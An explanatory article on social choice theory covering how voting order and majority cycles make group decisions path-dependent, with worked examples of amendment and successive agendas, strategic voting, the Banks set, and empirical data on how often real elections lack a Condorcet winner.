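# How voting order and incompatible bundles make group choices unstable

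## What it means for an outcome to depend on the order of votes

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into a single decision. One of its oldest findings is that when a group chooses among three or more options through a series of majority votes, the same people with the same opinions can reach different decisions depending on which vote they take first. A related problem can arise when a group splits one decision into several issues and votes on each separately. Each answer can have majority support even though the answers don't fit together. Both problems can occur even when no one is confused or dishonest. Committees, parliaments and boards regularly vote in sequences like these, and someone has to choose the order.

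The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the underlying puzzle in 1785. McLean and Hewitt (1994), in *Condorcet*, provide an English version of his passage on an election between three candidates. The Scottish economist Duncan Black worked out much of the theory anew in a 1948 article and a 1958 book. In the book's reprint, *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, Black (1987) recalls that he first tried to publish without knowing that the theory had a history.

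### Rankings, majorities and agendas

An *alternative* is a complete outcome that the group could choose, such as a candidate, a version of a bill, or a way of spending a grant. Doing nothing is also an alternative if the group is free to reject everything. Each voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* requires each ranking to be complete, meaning that the voter ranks one of any two alternatives above the other, and transitive, meaning that a voter who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. In this field, a "consistent" voter is simply one whose ranking is transitive, and such a voter may still be selfish or badly informed. The list of all the voters' rankings is the *profile*.

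The profile determines the result of every two-way vote the group might hold, if everyone votes by their true ranking. One alternative beats another if more voters rank it above the other than below. The *majority relation* is the record of all these results, including those of the many votes that are never held. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, rules out ties by assuming an odd number of voters, no indifference and no abstentions.

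An alternative that beats every other is a *Condorcet winner*. A profile can have at most one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. It can also have none, because the majority relation may contain a *majority cycle*, in which, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Black noted this in his 1948 article, writing that "no motion need exist" which can get a majority over every other (quoted in Vlek 2009, *Duncan Black*).

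With only two alternatives, one vote settles the matter, and majority voting has a strong claim to be the right way to hold it. As Miller recounts, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, breaks any tie as soon as one voter shifts, and never counts a vote against the side it supports. With three alternatives, the group needs more than one majority vote, and the order of those votes can affect the result.

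That order is part of the *agenda*, the fixed sequence of votes, including which alternatives the group compares at each step. The *agenda setter* is the person or body that decides it. Under an *amendment agenda*, the usual form in English-speaking legislatures, the group votes between two alternatives, then between the winner and the next one, until it has considered them all. Black described much the same thing as "ordinary committee procedure", in which a committee chooses between a motion and an amendment, and the winner faces the next proposal. Parliaments in much of continental Europe and Latin America prefer a *successive agenda*, in which members vote on the alternatives one at a time and either accept one, which ends the process, or reject it for good.

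The outcome also depends on how people vote under an agenda. Someone who votes *sincerely* supports the option they prefer at each step, without regard to later votes. Someone who votes *strategically* first works out how the later votes will go, then supports the option that leads to the final outcome they prefer.

A group's choice is *path-dependent* when the same preferences give different outcomes under different voting orders. *Strategic Voting and the Degree of Path-Dependence* (Lehtinen, 2014) uses the term in this sense.

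### Three voters and three alternatives

Suppose a board of three has money for one project and three proposals on the table.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority relation is a cycle. Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, so B beats C by 2 to 1. Voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so C beats A by 2 to 1. Each option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

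An amendment agenda over three alternatives has three versions, which differ only in which alternative is left out of the first vote. With sincere voting, they proceed as follows.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The three orders give three different outcomes, and each time the alternative that entered last wins. This happens in any three-way cycle, because every alternative beats one rival and loses to the other. The winner of the first vote has already faced the rival it beats, so it must lose to the remaining one in the second vote.

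In *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, Grofman works the same cycle through the same three orders, but makes the example more realistic by adding a status quo and a final vote on whether to adopt the surviving proposal. For any given proposal, two of the three members prefer it to the status quo. The last proposal to enter still wins in each order, and it then beats the status quo by two votes to one. The final vote offers no protection against the effect of voting order here, because it compares the survivor only with the status quo, while the dissatisfied members wanted a different proposal.

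Under the first of the three orders, the minutes would show that the board chose A over B and then C over A, both times by a clear majority. They would not show that voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, because B was eliminated before the board could vote on that pair. So a reader would naturally conclude that the board likes C best, A next and B least. Miller points out that m alternatives form m(m−1)/2 pairs, but an amendment agenda holds votes on only m−1 of them. That is two of the three pairs for three alternatives, and nine of the forty-five for ten. The votes a group takes under this procedure can therefore never reveal a cycle.

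Entering late also helps in larger contests, since a late entrant has fewer opponents to beat. Grofman credits Black with the theorem that, under sincere voting, the later an alternative enters, the better its chance of winning. It can still lose, however. An alternative that everyone ranks last loses no matter when it enters, and with four or more alternatives, the last entrant can lose even if it belongs to the cycle. Grofman also shows that the theorem fails when members vote strategically.

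The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Lehtinen counts n!/2 amendment agendas for n alternatives, which gives 3 for three alternatives, 12 for four and 2,520 for seven. An organiser who picks an order because it seems natural is still choosing among these agendas, and the choice may matter a good deal unless one alternative beats all the others.

### How consistent people make an inconsistent group

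A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. The loop in the example is possible because the majorities that produce it are not all made up of the same people.

Voters 1 and 3 form the majority for A over B, and voters 1 and 2 form the majority for B over C. These majorities are different groups, and only voter 1 belongs to both. Transitivity therefore requires only voter 1 to prefer A to C, which voter 1 does. Voters 2 and 3 can consistently prefer C to A, and they form the majority for C over A.

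The same reasoning applies to every majority cycle. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one member, but three majorities need not all share a member. In a three-way cycle they cannot, because that member would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent ranking allows. Miller objects to the singular phrase "cyclical majority" because a cycle always involves at least three distinct majorities.

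Each consistent voter can belong to at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle, so the majorities' shares of the electorate add up to at most 200 per cent. At least one majority is therefore no larger than two thirds. The example reaches this limit, with all three majorities at exactly two thirds.

The same cycle can occur in large groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents Condorcet's paradox with the same three rankings, each held by a third of a group of any size. In an assembly of 300, every pairwise vote would be 200 to 100, and the results would still form a cycle.

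### A cycle, path dependence and manipulation

People who discuss these cases often run together three things that need different evidence.

Whether a cycle exists depends on the voters' preferences, not on the voting procedure. To establish that there is one, you need to know how the voters rank the alternatives.

Path dependence is a fact about preferences together with a procedure. Take the three voters again, and let each of them hand in a full ranking at once, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Every alternative gets three points. The cycle is still there, and the board still has a tie to break, but no sequence of votes exists for the outcome to depend on. (Rules of this kind have faults of their own; Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more alternatives satisfies a short list of plausible conditions all at once.)

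Under an amendment agenda, a cycle can exist without making the outcome depend on the order of votes. If a fourth proposal, D, is added and all three voters rank it second, the rankings become ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. A, B and C still form a cycle, but D beats A with the votes of 2 and 3, B with the votes of 1 and 3, and C with the votes of 1 and 2. D is the Condorcet winner although it is nobody's first choice, and under sincere voting it wins in all twelve orders. Miller argues that this happens because the Condorcet winner has to enter at some point, and it then defeats whatever it meets there and everything that comes later. Lehtinen writes that cyclic preferences are sufficient for path dependence. That is right for his three-alternative example, where the cycle includes every alternative, but not when a Condorcet winner beats every alternative in the cycle.

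Path dependence can also occur when the majority relation has no cycle, so ruling out a cycle does not show that the order of votes did not affect the outcome. Lehtinen gives a case in which voters act strategically while unsure of one another's preferences. Path dependence also happens when a group decides linked issues one at a time.

Agenda manipulation is the deliberate use of path dependence to get a preferred outcome. A chair who favours C, knows the rankings and schedules A against B first has manipulated the board. If the chair had simply taken the proposals in the order they arrived, the votes and the result might have been exactly the same, but there would have been no manipulation. An accusation of manipulation therefore needs evidence of what the agenda setter knew and intended, while a finding of path dependence only requires showing that a different order would have given a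 different result. Members on the losing side may have a fair complaint about that dependence even if the chair acted in good faith.

Grofman describes three ways to manipulate a committee: changing the order of votes, adding or withdrawing alternatives, and voting against one's own preferences. A chair who controls the order often also has some say over which proposals reach the floor.

Anyone who has to run a sequence of votes, or judge one afterwards, needs answers to the following questions.

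1. Does the majority relation put the alternatives in a clear ranking, or at least put one of them above all the rest, or does it run in a cycle?
2. What outcome does the planned order produce if people vote sincerely, and what if they vote strategically?
3. Which outcomes could the agenda setter reach by choosing a different order, and what limits that power?
4. In a vote that has already taken place, did the order decide the result, and how good is the evidence about what the voters preferred?
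5. If the group divides the decision into separate issues, does what people want on one issue depend on the answers to the others?
6. Can all the propositions that the group accepts one by one be true, or be carried out, together?
7. Which voting rule would leave less to the order, and what does the group give up by adopting it?
8. Where an AI system combines the values of many people, or several objectives, which of these difficulties come with it?

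## Checking whether a majority ranking exists

Anyone who has the voters' full rankings can check for a majority cycle just by counting. For each pair of alternatives, they count how many voters rank the first above the second and how many rank the second above the first, then enter both numbers in a table with a row and a column for every alternative.

Suppose the three members of a board rank four proposals ABDC, BDCA and CABD. Each cell below gives the number of members who rank the row's proposal above the column's. The last column counts the two-way votes each proposal would win.

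| | A | B | C | D | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | – | 1 |

No proposal has three wins, so the board has no Condorcet winner.

The column of wins also provides a quick check for cycles in the rest of the table. Without ties or cycles, the majority relation ranks all m alternatives, so the top one has m−1 wins, the next has m−2, and so on down to zero. If there are no ties and two alternatives have the same number of wins, there must be a cycle. The cycle may lie entirely below a Condorcet winner, in which case it matters only if the group also wants a runner-up or the winner drops out.

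With an even number of voters, two alternatives can tie. An alternative that ties with one rival and beats all the others is not a Condorcet winner, although nothing beats it. A table with ties can therefore lack a Condorcet winner without containing a cycle, and some published counts of "elections without a Condorcet winner" include such cases.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the next step is to find the *top cycle*, the smallest set of alternatives whose members all beat everything outside it. The procedure is to start with an alternative that has the most wins, then keep adding any alternative that beats one already in the set until no more qualify. The starting alternative must belong to the top cycle because every member beats all the outsiders, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders and so has fewer wins. For this board, we start with A, add C because it beats A, and then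 add B and D because both beat C. All four proposals are in the top cycle, and a single loop runs through them: A beats B, B beats D, D beats C, and C beats A.

D is in the top cycle because D beats C, C beats A and A beats B. D even wins under one order of votes, although all three members rank B above D, so being in the top cycle doesn't show that an option is good.

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any set of two-way majority results can come from voters with consistent rankings. To make A beat B without changing any other result, his proof adds one voter with the ranking ABCD and another with DCAB. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Repeating this for each pair takes m(m−1) voters for m alternatives, or twelve voters for four. To rule out a cycle, an organiser therefore needs either the table of two-way results or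 some knowledge of how the members' preferences are structured, even if the members are all reasonable people.

### Preferences that lie along a line

Black found the best-known structure that prevents cycles, called *single-peaked* preferences. McCune and Wilson (2026) explain in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* that preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be ordered along a horizontal axis so that a graph of each voter's preferences has only one peak. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Preferences over budgets are often single-peaked, since someone who wants to spend a lot will usually prefer a medium budget to a small one. A voter who ranks a large budget first and a medium one last does not fit this pattern.

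With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite, M, is the Condorcet winner. The median voter is the middle one when voters are ordered from left to right by their favourites. In a vote between M and any alternative to its left, everyone whose favourite is M or further right prefers M, because they like alternatives less the further left they are from their favourite. These voters are a majority because they include the median voter and everyone to the right. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to alternatives to the right of M.

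Single-peaked preferences also rule out cycles among the alternatives below M, the median favourite. If M is removed, preferences over the remaining alternatives are still single-peaked, so a new median favourite beats all the others. Repeating this ranks every alternative.

With three alternatives, preferences pass the test for single-peakedness if at least one alternative comes last on nobody's ballot. That alternative goes in the middle of the line. With more alternatives, a quick first check is to look at which ones are ranked last. Only the two ends of the line can come last, so three different last-place alternatives rule out single-peakedness. The board's members put C, A and D last, so their preferences fail.

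A profile that passes this check still needs a line that fits every ballot. A line fits a ballot if the ballot's top two alternatives, top three, and so on each form an unbroken stretch of the line. Four alternatives have only 12 possible lines, counting mirror images as one, and six have 360, so a short program can try them all. For longer lists, Bartholdi and Trick published a fast algorithm in 1986.

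Failing the test doesn't prove that there is a cycle. The rankings DABC, CDBA and ADCB put three different alternatives last, but the majority relation still ranks D first, then A, C and B. Amartya Sen's *value restriction* is a looser condition that doesn't require placing the alternatives on a line. It holds if every group of three alternatives contains one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that no voter ranks last, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. If it holds, the number of voters is odd, and no voter is indifferent between any alternatives, there is no cycle.

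A large electorate will fail even that condition, because among thousands of people somebody holds almost every possible ranking. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, argue that approximate agreement is usually enough. In their view, voters need only rank the ideologically middle party in any group of three last less often than the other two. They used post-election surveys in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and turned the ratings into rankings. In their sample for the 2017 Dutch election, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents put the centrist party D66 last among the three leading parties in their comparison, and about 80 per cent had single-peaked preferences. D66 was the Condorcet winner, although it received only 12 per cent of the actual vote.

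### The chance of a cycle when all rankings are equally likely

Theorists traditionally estimate how common cycles are by assuming that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. They call this assumption *impartial culture*.

With three voters and three alternatives, each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 216 profiles. A cycle appears only if the voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB between them, or the three reversed rankings. There are six ways to assign each set to the voters, so 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, or 1 in 18 (5.6 per cent).

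As the number of voters grows, the figure settles at about 8.8 per cent. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, list Guilbaud's 1952 work as the earliest source of an explicit formula for three alternatives. The result follows from how A's two contests are linked. A voter who ranks A first supports A against both B and C, one who ranks A last opposes A in both, and only a voter with A in the middle splits. This gives A's two margins of victory a correlation of 1/3. In a large electorate the margins follow a normal distribution, and the chance that both are positive is

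1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 0.304.

Each of the three alternatives has a 0.304 probability of being the Condorcet winner, and there can be only one, so the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is 3 × 0.304, or about 91.2 per cent. The remaining 8.8 per cent is the probability of a cycle.

The chance that a large electorate has no Condorcet winner rises with the number of alternatives. It is about 18 per cent with four alternatives, 25 per cent with five and 49 per cent with ten, and it approaches 100 per cent as more are added.

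The chance of a cycle anywhere in the majority relation, including below a Condorcet winner, also approaches 1 as the number of alternatives grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a short proof that divides the alternatives into separate small groups, each with the same fixed chance of containing a cycle. The chance that no group contains a cycle shrinks geometrically as groups are added. With three voters and thirty alternatives, ten separate groups of three give at least a 43 per cent chance of a cycle, before counting any other triplets.

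These numbers don't describe real elections, though they are often quoted as if they did. Under impartial culture, the expected result of every two-way contest is a tie, so only chance separates the alternatives. Real voters lean one way or another. Barbaro and Kurella tested whether the ranks respondents gave each party or candidate could have come from a uniform random distribution, and rejected that in 1,422 of 1,429 cases.

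Caizergues and colleagues also study the Mallows model, in which one reference ranking is the most likely and other rankings are less likely the more swaps of neighbouring alternatives it takes to reach them from it. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the reference ranking's top alternative is the Condorcet winner goes to 1, even if voters lean only slightly toward that ranking.

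Having many voters doesn't by itself remove cycles, though. It makes the result match the underlying pattern of preferences, which may itself be cyclic. The case for expecting few cycles in elections has to rest on data about how people's preferences are structured.

### How often real votes contain cycles

Ranked ballots are the best evidence because they record more than a first choice. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) collected 182 single-winner elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. A candidate with such a majority is always the Condorcet winner, so leaving those elections out makes a missing Condorcet winner more likely in this sample. Even so, only one of the 182, the 2021 city council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, had no Condorcet winner.

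Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined a larger collection of elections while testing a new voting method. Their American data overlap with Graham-Squire and McCune's but run to 2024 and include a second case, a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. In head-to-head comparisons, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), this was the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank all the candidates.

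An older estimate is much higher. Van Deemen's 2014 review of earlier research found the paradox in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent.

| Data | Source | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US elections without a first-round majority | Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 | 1 |
| US ranked elections | Todd and Volić | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | Todd and Volić | 1,070 | 14 |
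| Australian state and mayoral elections | Todd and Volić | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls, mostly small | Todd and Volić | 22,309 | 5,884 |
| Surveys after national elections | Barbaro and Kurella | 253 | 1 |
| Elections in earlier research | Van Deemen | 265 | 25 |

Van Deemen's rate is probably too high for elections in general, because researchers are more likely to write up a vote with a paradox than one without. He concluded that the question was unsettled, and Barbaro and Kurella attribute this largely to a lack of reliable data.

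Their own survey covers 59 countries. They found no cycle in 212 parliamentary elections and one in 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. The Peruvian cycle was fragile. About 74 per cent of 10,000 resamples of the respondents had no cycle, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. They also checked every group of three parties or candidates, 8,099 in all, and found a cycle in 5. In four cases a cycle lay below a Condorcet winner. Their data cover parties and candidates in national contests, so they provide little evidence about votes on bills or budgets.

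A group with close results isn't necessarily close to a cycle. In the Dutch sample, the conservative VVD led GroenLinks by 8 respondents and trailed D66 by 15. Reversing both results would create a cycle. Adding 16 people to the sample would do this only if all of them ranked GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 third, a ranking held by only about 5 per cent of respondents. Most newcomers would support at least one of the two existing results.

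In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001), the Danish political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported a cycle in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. He later acknowledged that such data describe a hypothetical choice, because Danes don't elect their prime minister directly. In *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (2016), he found another possible cycle among 355 Republican voters polled in spring 2015. Scott Walker beat Jeb Bush by 46 per cent to 42, Bush beat Ted Cruz by 49 to 40, and Cruz beat Walker by 41 to 36. None of the three leads was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so Republicans as a whole may not have had cyclic majorities. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) treat this as a separate problem from cycles, and say that a sample "misrepresents" the population if its majority preferences differ from the population's.

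### Why a committee may be different

The online polls in the table differ sharply from the public elections. More than a quarter had no Condorcet winner, partly because of ties, which are common when few people vote. The polls that did have a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, compared with more than 70,000 voters and five candidates in the American elections.

The number of voters seems to account for much of the difference. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, analysed an earlier set of its polls and found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. A few unusual rankings can reverse a majority in a small group, but they tend to cancel out in a large one, leaving whatever structure the voters' rankings share.

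Committees also face different kinds of choices from national electorates. Candidates for national office tend to differ along a few familiar lines of conflict, while a committee may be dividing money. If three departments share a grant and two votes decide, any split loses to another that takes money from one department and gives more to the other two. Committee members can also write new proposals during the meeting, which voters can't do on election day.

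The low rates from public elections are therefore good evidence about those elections, but they offer little reassurance to a board of nine choosing among six spending plans. The board can build its own table in a few minutes.

### When the rankings are incomplete

Most votes don't leave enough of a record to check whether a majority ranking exists. An ordinary ballot shows only a voter's first choice, and the minutes of an amendment agenda cover only some of the pairs of options. Polls rarely supply the missing comparisons. Kurrild-Klitgaard found only four published polls from the 2016 American presidential race that used head-to-head questions for more than the two leading candidates. The low count of known cycles is partly due to how rarely anyone has had the data to detect one.

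Ranked ballots can be incomplete too. In 72 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, the rules stopped voters from ranking all the candidates, and many people choose to rank only one or two. The usual practice is to treat all unranked candidates as tied for last. That is reasonable for counting votes, but it doesn't show which of the unranked candidates those voters would have preferred.

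The Minneapolis race had five candidates, and voters could rank three. The table below follows from the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune report for the last three candidates: Cam Gordon, Yusra Arab and Robin Wonsley Worlobah.

| Contest | For the winner | For the loser | Margin | Ballots that rank neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab beats Gordon | 4,324 | 4,099 | 225 | 492 |
| Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708 | 3,635 | 73 | 1,572 |
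| Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056 | 4,037 | 19 | 822 |

(Todd and Volić get a margin of 15 in the last contest and the same margins in the other two.)

In every contest, the number of ballots that rank neither candidate far exceeds the margin. The 1,572 voters who ranked only Arab among these three expressed no view between Gordon and Worlobah. If 823 of them preferred Worlobah and the rest Gordon, Worlobah would beat both rivals. If instead 421 of the 822 voters who ranked only Gordon preferred Arab and the rest Worlobah, Arab would beat both. Some of these voters may have been indifferent between the two candidates they left unranked. The recorded ballots contain a cycle, but we can't tell from them whether the voters' full preferences did.

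## Working out the result of a given order of votes

A chair can use the table of two-way results to work out in advance what a planned order of votes will produce. The answer depends on the type of agenda and on whether members vote sincerely or strategically. For the board of three with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the order A, B, C leads to these outcomes.

| | Sincere voting | Strategic voting |
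|---|---|---|
| Amendment agenda | C | B |
| Successive agenda | B | A |

Nobody's preferences change from one cell to the next, and neither does the order, yet each of the three proposals wins somewhere.

### When everyone votes sincerely

For an amendment agenda, the chair only has to keep track of a running winner. Here A beats B, and then C beats A.

Under a successive agenda, the board votes on A, then on B if it rejects A, and C is the outcome if it rejects both. Barberà and Gerber (2017) note in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* that the meaning of non-strategic, or sincere, voting is less obvious here than under an amendment agenda. Someone who rejects A doesn't yet know what they will get instead. One simple convention is that a sincere voter accepts an alternative only if it is their favourite among those still available. Only voter 1 then accepts A, so the board rejects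 it by 2 to 1. The board then accepts B, because voters 1 and 2 prefer it to C.

A more cautious convention would have each voter choose the branch that avoids their worst remaining alternative. Voter 3 would then accept A for fear of getting B, and A would win. The political scientists Nicholas Miller and Thomas Schwartz argued over sincere voting on agenda trees in the journal *Public Choice* between 2008 and 2010, as the list *Papers on Agendas and Voting Procedures* records. Anyone who reports a sincere result under a successive agenda should therefore state the convention. The sincere results below assume that voters accept only their favourite.

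On that assumption, a successive agenda can eliminate a Condorcet winner in the first vote. In the earlier rankings ADBC, BDCA and CDAB, the Condorcet winner, D, is nobody's first choice, so all three members reject it if the board votes on it first.

### Solving the tree backwards

Strategic voters have to know where each vote leads, and picturing the agenda as a tree helps. The tree for the amendment order A, B, C starts with a vote between A and B. If A wins, the next vote is between A and C, and if B wins, it is between B and C.

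The calculation starts from the last votes, where nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. C beats A, so if A wins the first vote, C wins overall. B beats C, so if B wins the first vote, B wins overall. The first vote, between A and B, therefore decides whether the final result is C or B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so they both vote for B, which goes on to win. Voter 1 votes against A, their favourite, because a win for A would lead to C, their last choice.

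The successive agenda works the same way. If the board rejects A, it will accept B, since B beats C. The vote on A is therefore a choice between A and B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A, so the board accepts it and stops.

Robin Farquharson's 1969 book *Theory of Voting* introduced this kind of analysis under the name "sophisticated voting". According to Horan's *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021), Farquharson didn't go beyond three alternatives, and McKelvey and Niemi showed in 1978 that working backwards gives the same result as repeatedly ruling out dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. At a last vote, supporting the alternative you like less is dominated. Once everyone rules that out, the same reasoning applies to the votes just before, and so on back to the first.

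This requires voters to know the majority relation and to expect the others to reason as they do. The chair also needs to know little more than the majority relation. Barberà and Gerber point out that the strategic outcome depends only on which alternative wins each pair, not on the rankings behind those wins. The table of two-way results is therefore enough for three of the four calculations. The fourth, sincere voting under a successive agenda, also requires knowing voters' favourites at each stage.

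Barberà and Gerber calculate each outcome with a formula that shortens the list by one alternative at a time. Let o(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) be the outcome when strategic voters face the alternatives in that order.

- Under an amendment agenda, it is the majority winner between o(x₁, x₃, …, xₘ) and o(x₂, x₃, …, xₘ).
- Under a successive agenda, it is the majority winner between x₁ and o(x₂, …, xₘ).

If ties are possible, the chair also needs a rule for breaking them. Barberà and Gerber let the later alternative win, because legislatures usually put the status quo last and keep it unless something defeats it.

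The successive formula is easy to apply by hand. The chair finds the majority winner between the last two alternatives, compares it with the alternative before them, and continues to the front of the list. Sincere voting under an amendment agenda follows the same calculation, but starting from the front of the list. Strategic voters with the successive order A, B, C therefore reach the same outcome, A, as sincere voters with the amendment order C, B, A.

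### A shortcut for amendment agendas

The tree for an amendment agenda grows quickly. With ten alternatives, it contains 511 possible votes. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published a much shorter method in 1984. *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight* (Miller, Grofman and Feld, 1990) explains how it works.

1. Write down the last alternative in the order.
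2. Go backwards through the others. Add an alternative to the list only if it beats everything already on it.
3. The last alternative to join the list is the outcome.

For the order A, B, C, the list starts with C. B beats C, so it joins the list. A beats B but loses to C, so it stays off, and B is the outcome. Shepsle and Weingast call the alternatives that stay off the list "innocuous" because removing them from the agenda wouldn't change the result.

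The shortcut is more useful with four proposals. For example, the members of the board from the previous section rank them ABDC, BDCA and CABD, so A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C.

Suppose the members vote sincerely in the amendment order A, B, C, D. A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, so D wins, even though all three members prefer B to D. Economists call D *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that at least one person prefers another available alternative and nobody prefers D to it. The board reached D through three majority decisions, but it never voted between B and D because B lost in the first vote.

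Now suppose the members vote strategically in the same order. The list starts with D. C loses to D and stays off. B beats D and joins, and A beats both B and D, so A wins. In the tree, the voting changes after A beats B, when the board has to choose between A and C. Voter 3 likes C best, but knows that C would then lose to D, which voter 3 ranks last. So voter 3 joins voter 1 in voting for A, and A goes on to beat D.

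All three members have to vote this way to be sure of avoiding D. Suppose the order is B, C, A, D and only voter 2 votes strategically. With sincere voting, B beats C, A beats B, and then A, voter 2's last choice, beats D. If voter 2 instead supports C in the first vote, C beats B and then A, but loses to D. Voter 2 gets their second choice instead of their last, but every member prefers B to D. Accurate Democracy's *Agenda Scams & Errors* describes a similar example used by the mathematician Philip Straffin.

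Four alternatives have twelve successive orders, the same number as amendment orders, because swapping the last two alternatives in a successive agenda doesn't change the outcome. Working through all 24 orders for this board gives the number in which each proposal wins.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment, sincere | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Amendment, strategic | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Successive, sincere | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
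| Successive, strategic | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Someone who knows the rankings and chooses the order can get any of the four proposals, or any of three if the board uses an amendment agenda and everyone votes strategically.

### Which alternatives strategic voters can end up with

The *Banks set*, named after the political scientist Jeffrey Banks, contains every alternative that can win in at least one amendment order when voters are strategic. For this board, those alternatives are A, B and C.

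*Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks, 1985) showed how to find the Banks set without trying every order of votes. A *chain* is a group of alternatives that the majority relation ranks from top to bottom without a cycle. It is *maximal* if adding any other alternative would create a cycle. The Banks set consists of the alternatives at the top of at least one maximal chain.

A chain's top alternative is in the Banks set if no alternative outside the chain beats every member of it. The results for the board's chains are as follows.

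- A beats B and D, and B beats D. The only outsider, C, loses to B. A is in the Banks set.
- B beats D and C, and D beats C. The outsider A loses to C. B is in the Banks set.
- C beats A. The outsiders B and D both lose to A. C is in the Banks set.
- D beats only C, so the only chains with D at the top are D alone and D with C. B beats both D and C, so it can go on top of either chain. D is not in the Banks set.

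This follows from the shortcut, because the list it builds is a chain. To make an alternative win, the setter puts the members of that alternative's chain at the end of the order, with the lowest-ranked member last, and all other alternatives before them. None of those earlier alternatives can join the list, because each loses to a member of the chain.

The argument that excludes D applies to any Pareto-dominated alternative. If everyone prefers B to D, then any majority that prefers D to a third alternative also prefers B to that alternative. B beats D and everything that D beats, so B can be added to the top of any chain that D heads. With an amendment agenda and fully informed strategic voters, no order of votes can produce a winner if everyone prefers another alternative on the agenda to it.

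This protection against unanimously bad outcomes doesn't take away the setter's influence. Banks proved that at least three alternatives can win whenever there is no Condorcet winner. If only one could win, the setter could make it lose by saving an alternative that beats it for the end. Banks uses a similar argument to rule out exactly two. In the three-way cycle, strategic voting doesn't reduce the number of possible outcomes. The winner still depends on which alternative enters last, but it is now the alternative that beats the last entrant instead of the last entrant itself.

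Banks found no simple way to calculate the set for a large number of alternatives, but a quicker test can rule some out. An alternative is *uncovered* if, for every rival, it beats either that rival or another alternative that beats that rival. Everything in the Banks set is uncovered, but Banks gives an example with nine alternatives in which one is uncovered and still can't win in any order. For this board, D fails the test because it loses to B and beats only C, which also loses to B.

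Many bodies require the status quo to enter last, which can narrow the possible winners further. The winner must then be at the top of a maximal chain that has the status quo at the bottom. If this board had that rule and its voters were strategic, the setter could not change the winner. Whatever the order, C would win if A were the status quo, B would win if C were, and A would win if B or D were.

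Miller and colleagues found that a committee can reach outcomes in the Banks set without strategic voting. The committee considers proposals one at a time, records each provisional decision, and adopts a new proposal only if a majority prefers it to the current decision and to every earlier one. They call this a process with "memory" and show that it mirrors strategic voting, which relies on foresight. If this board starts with A and considers B, C and D in turn, it keeps A over B and then replaces A with C. D beats C but loses to A, so the board keeps C. Unlike ordinary sincere voting, this process never elects D.

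The result also holds in some cases where members choose what goes on the agenda. Miller and colleagues study a process in which anyone can add a proposal, the proposals come to a vote in reverse order, and everyone acts strategically at both stages. The outcome is again in the Banks set. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton reach the same set in a model of agenda formation under amendment voting. Setters who can adapt their proposals as the votes proceed have more power than these models allow.

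### What an early or late place is worth

Under sincere voting, a late place helps an alternative in both successive and amendment agendas. In a successive agenda, the first alternative wins only if it is the favourite of a majority, while a later one competes with fewer alternatives.

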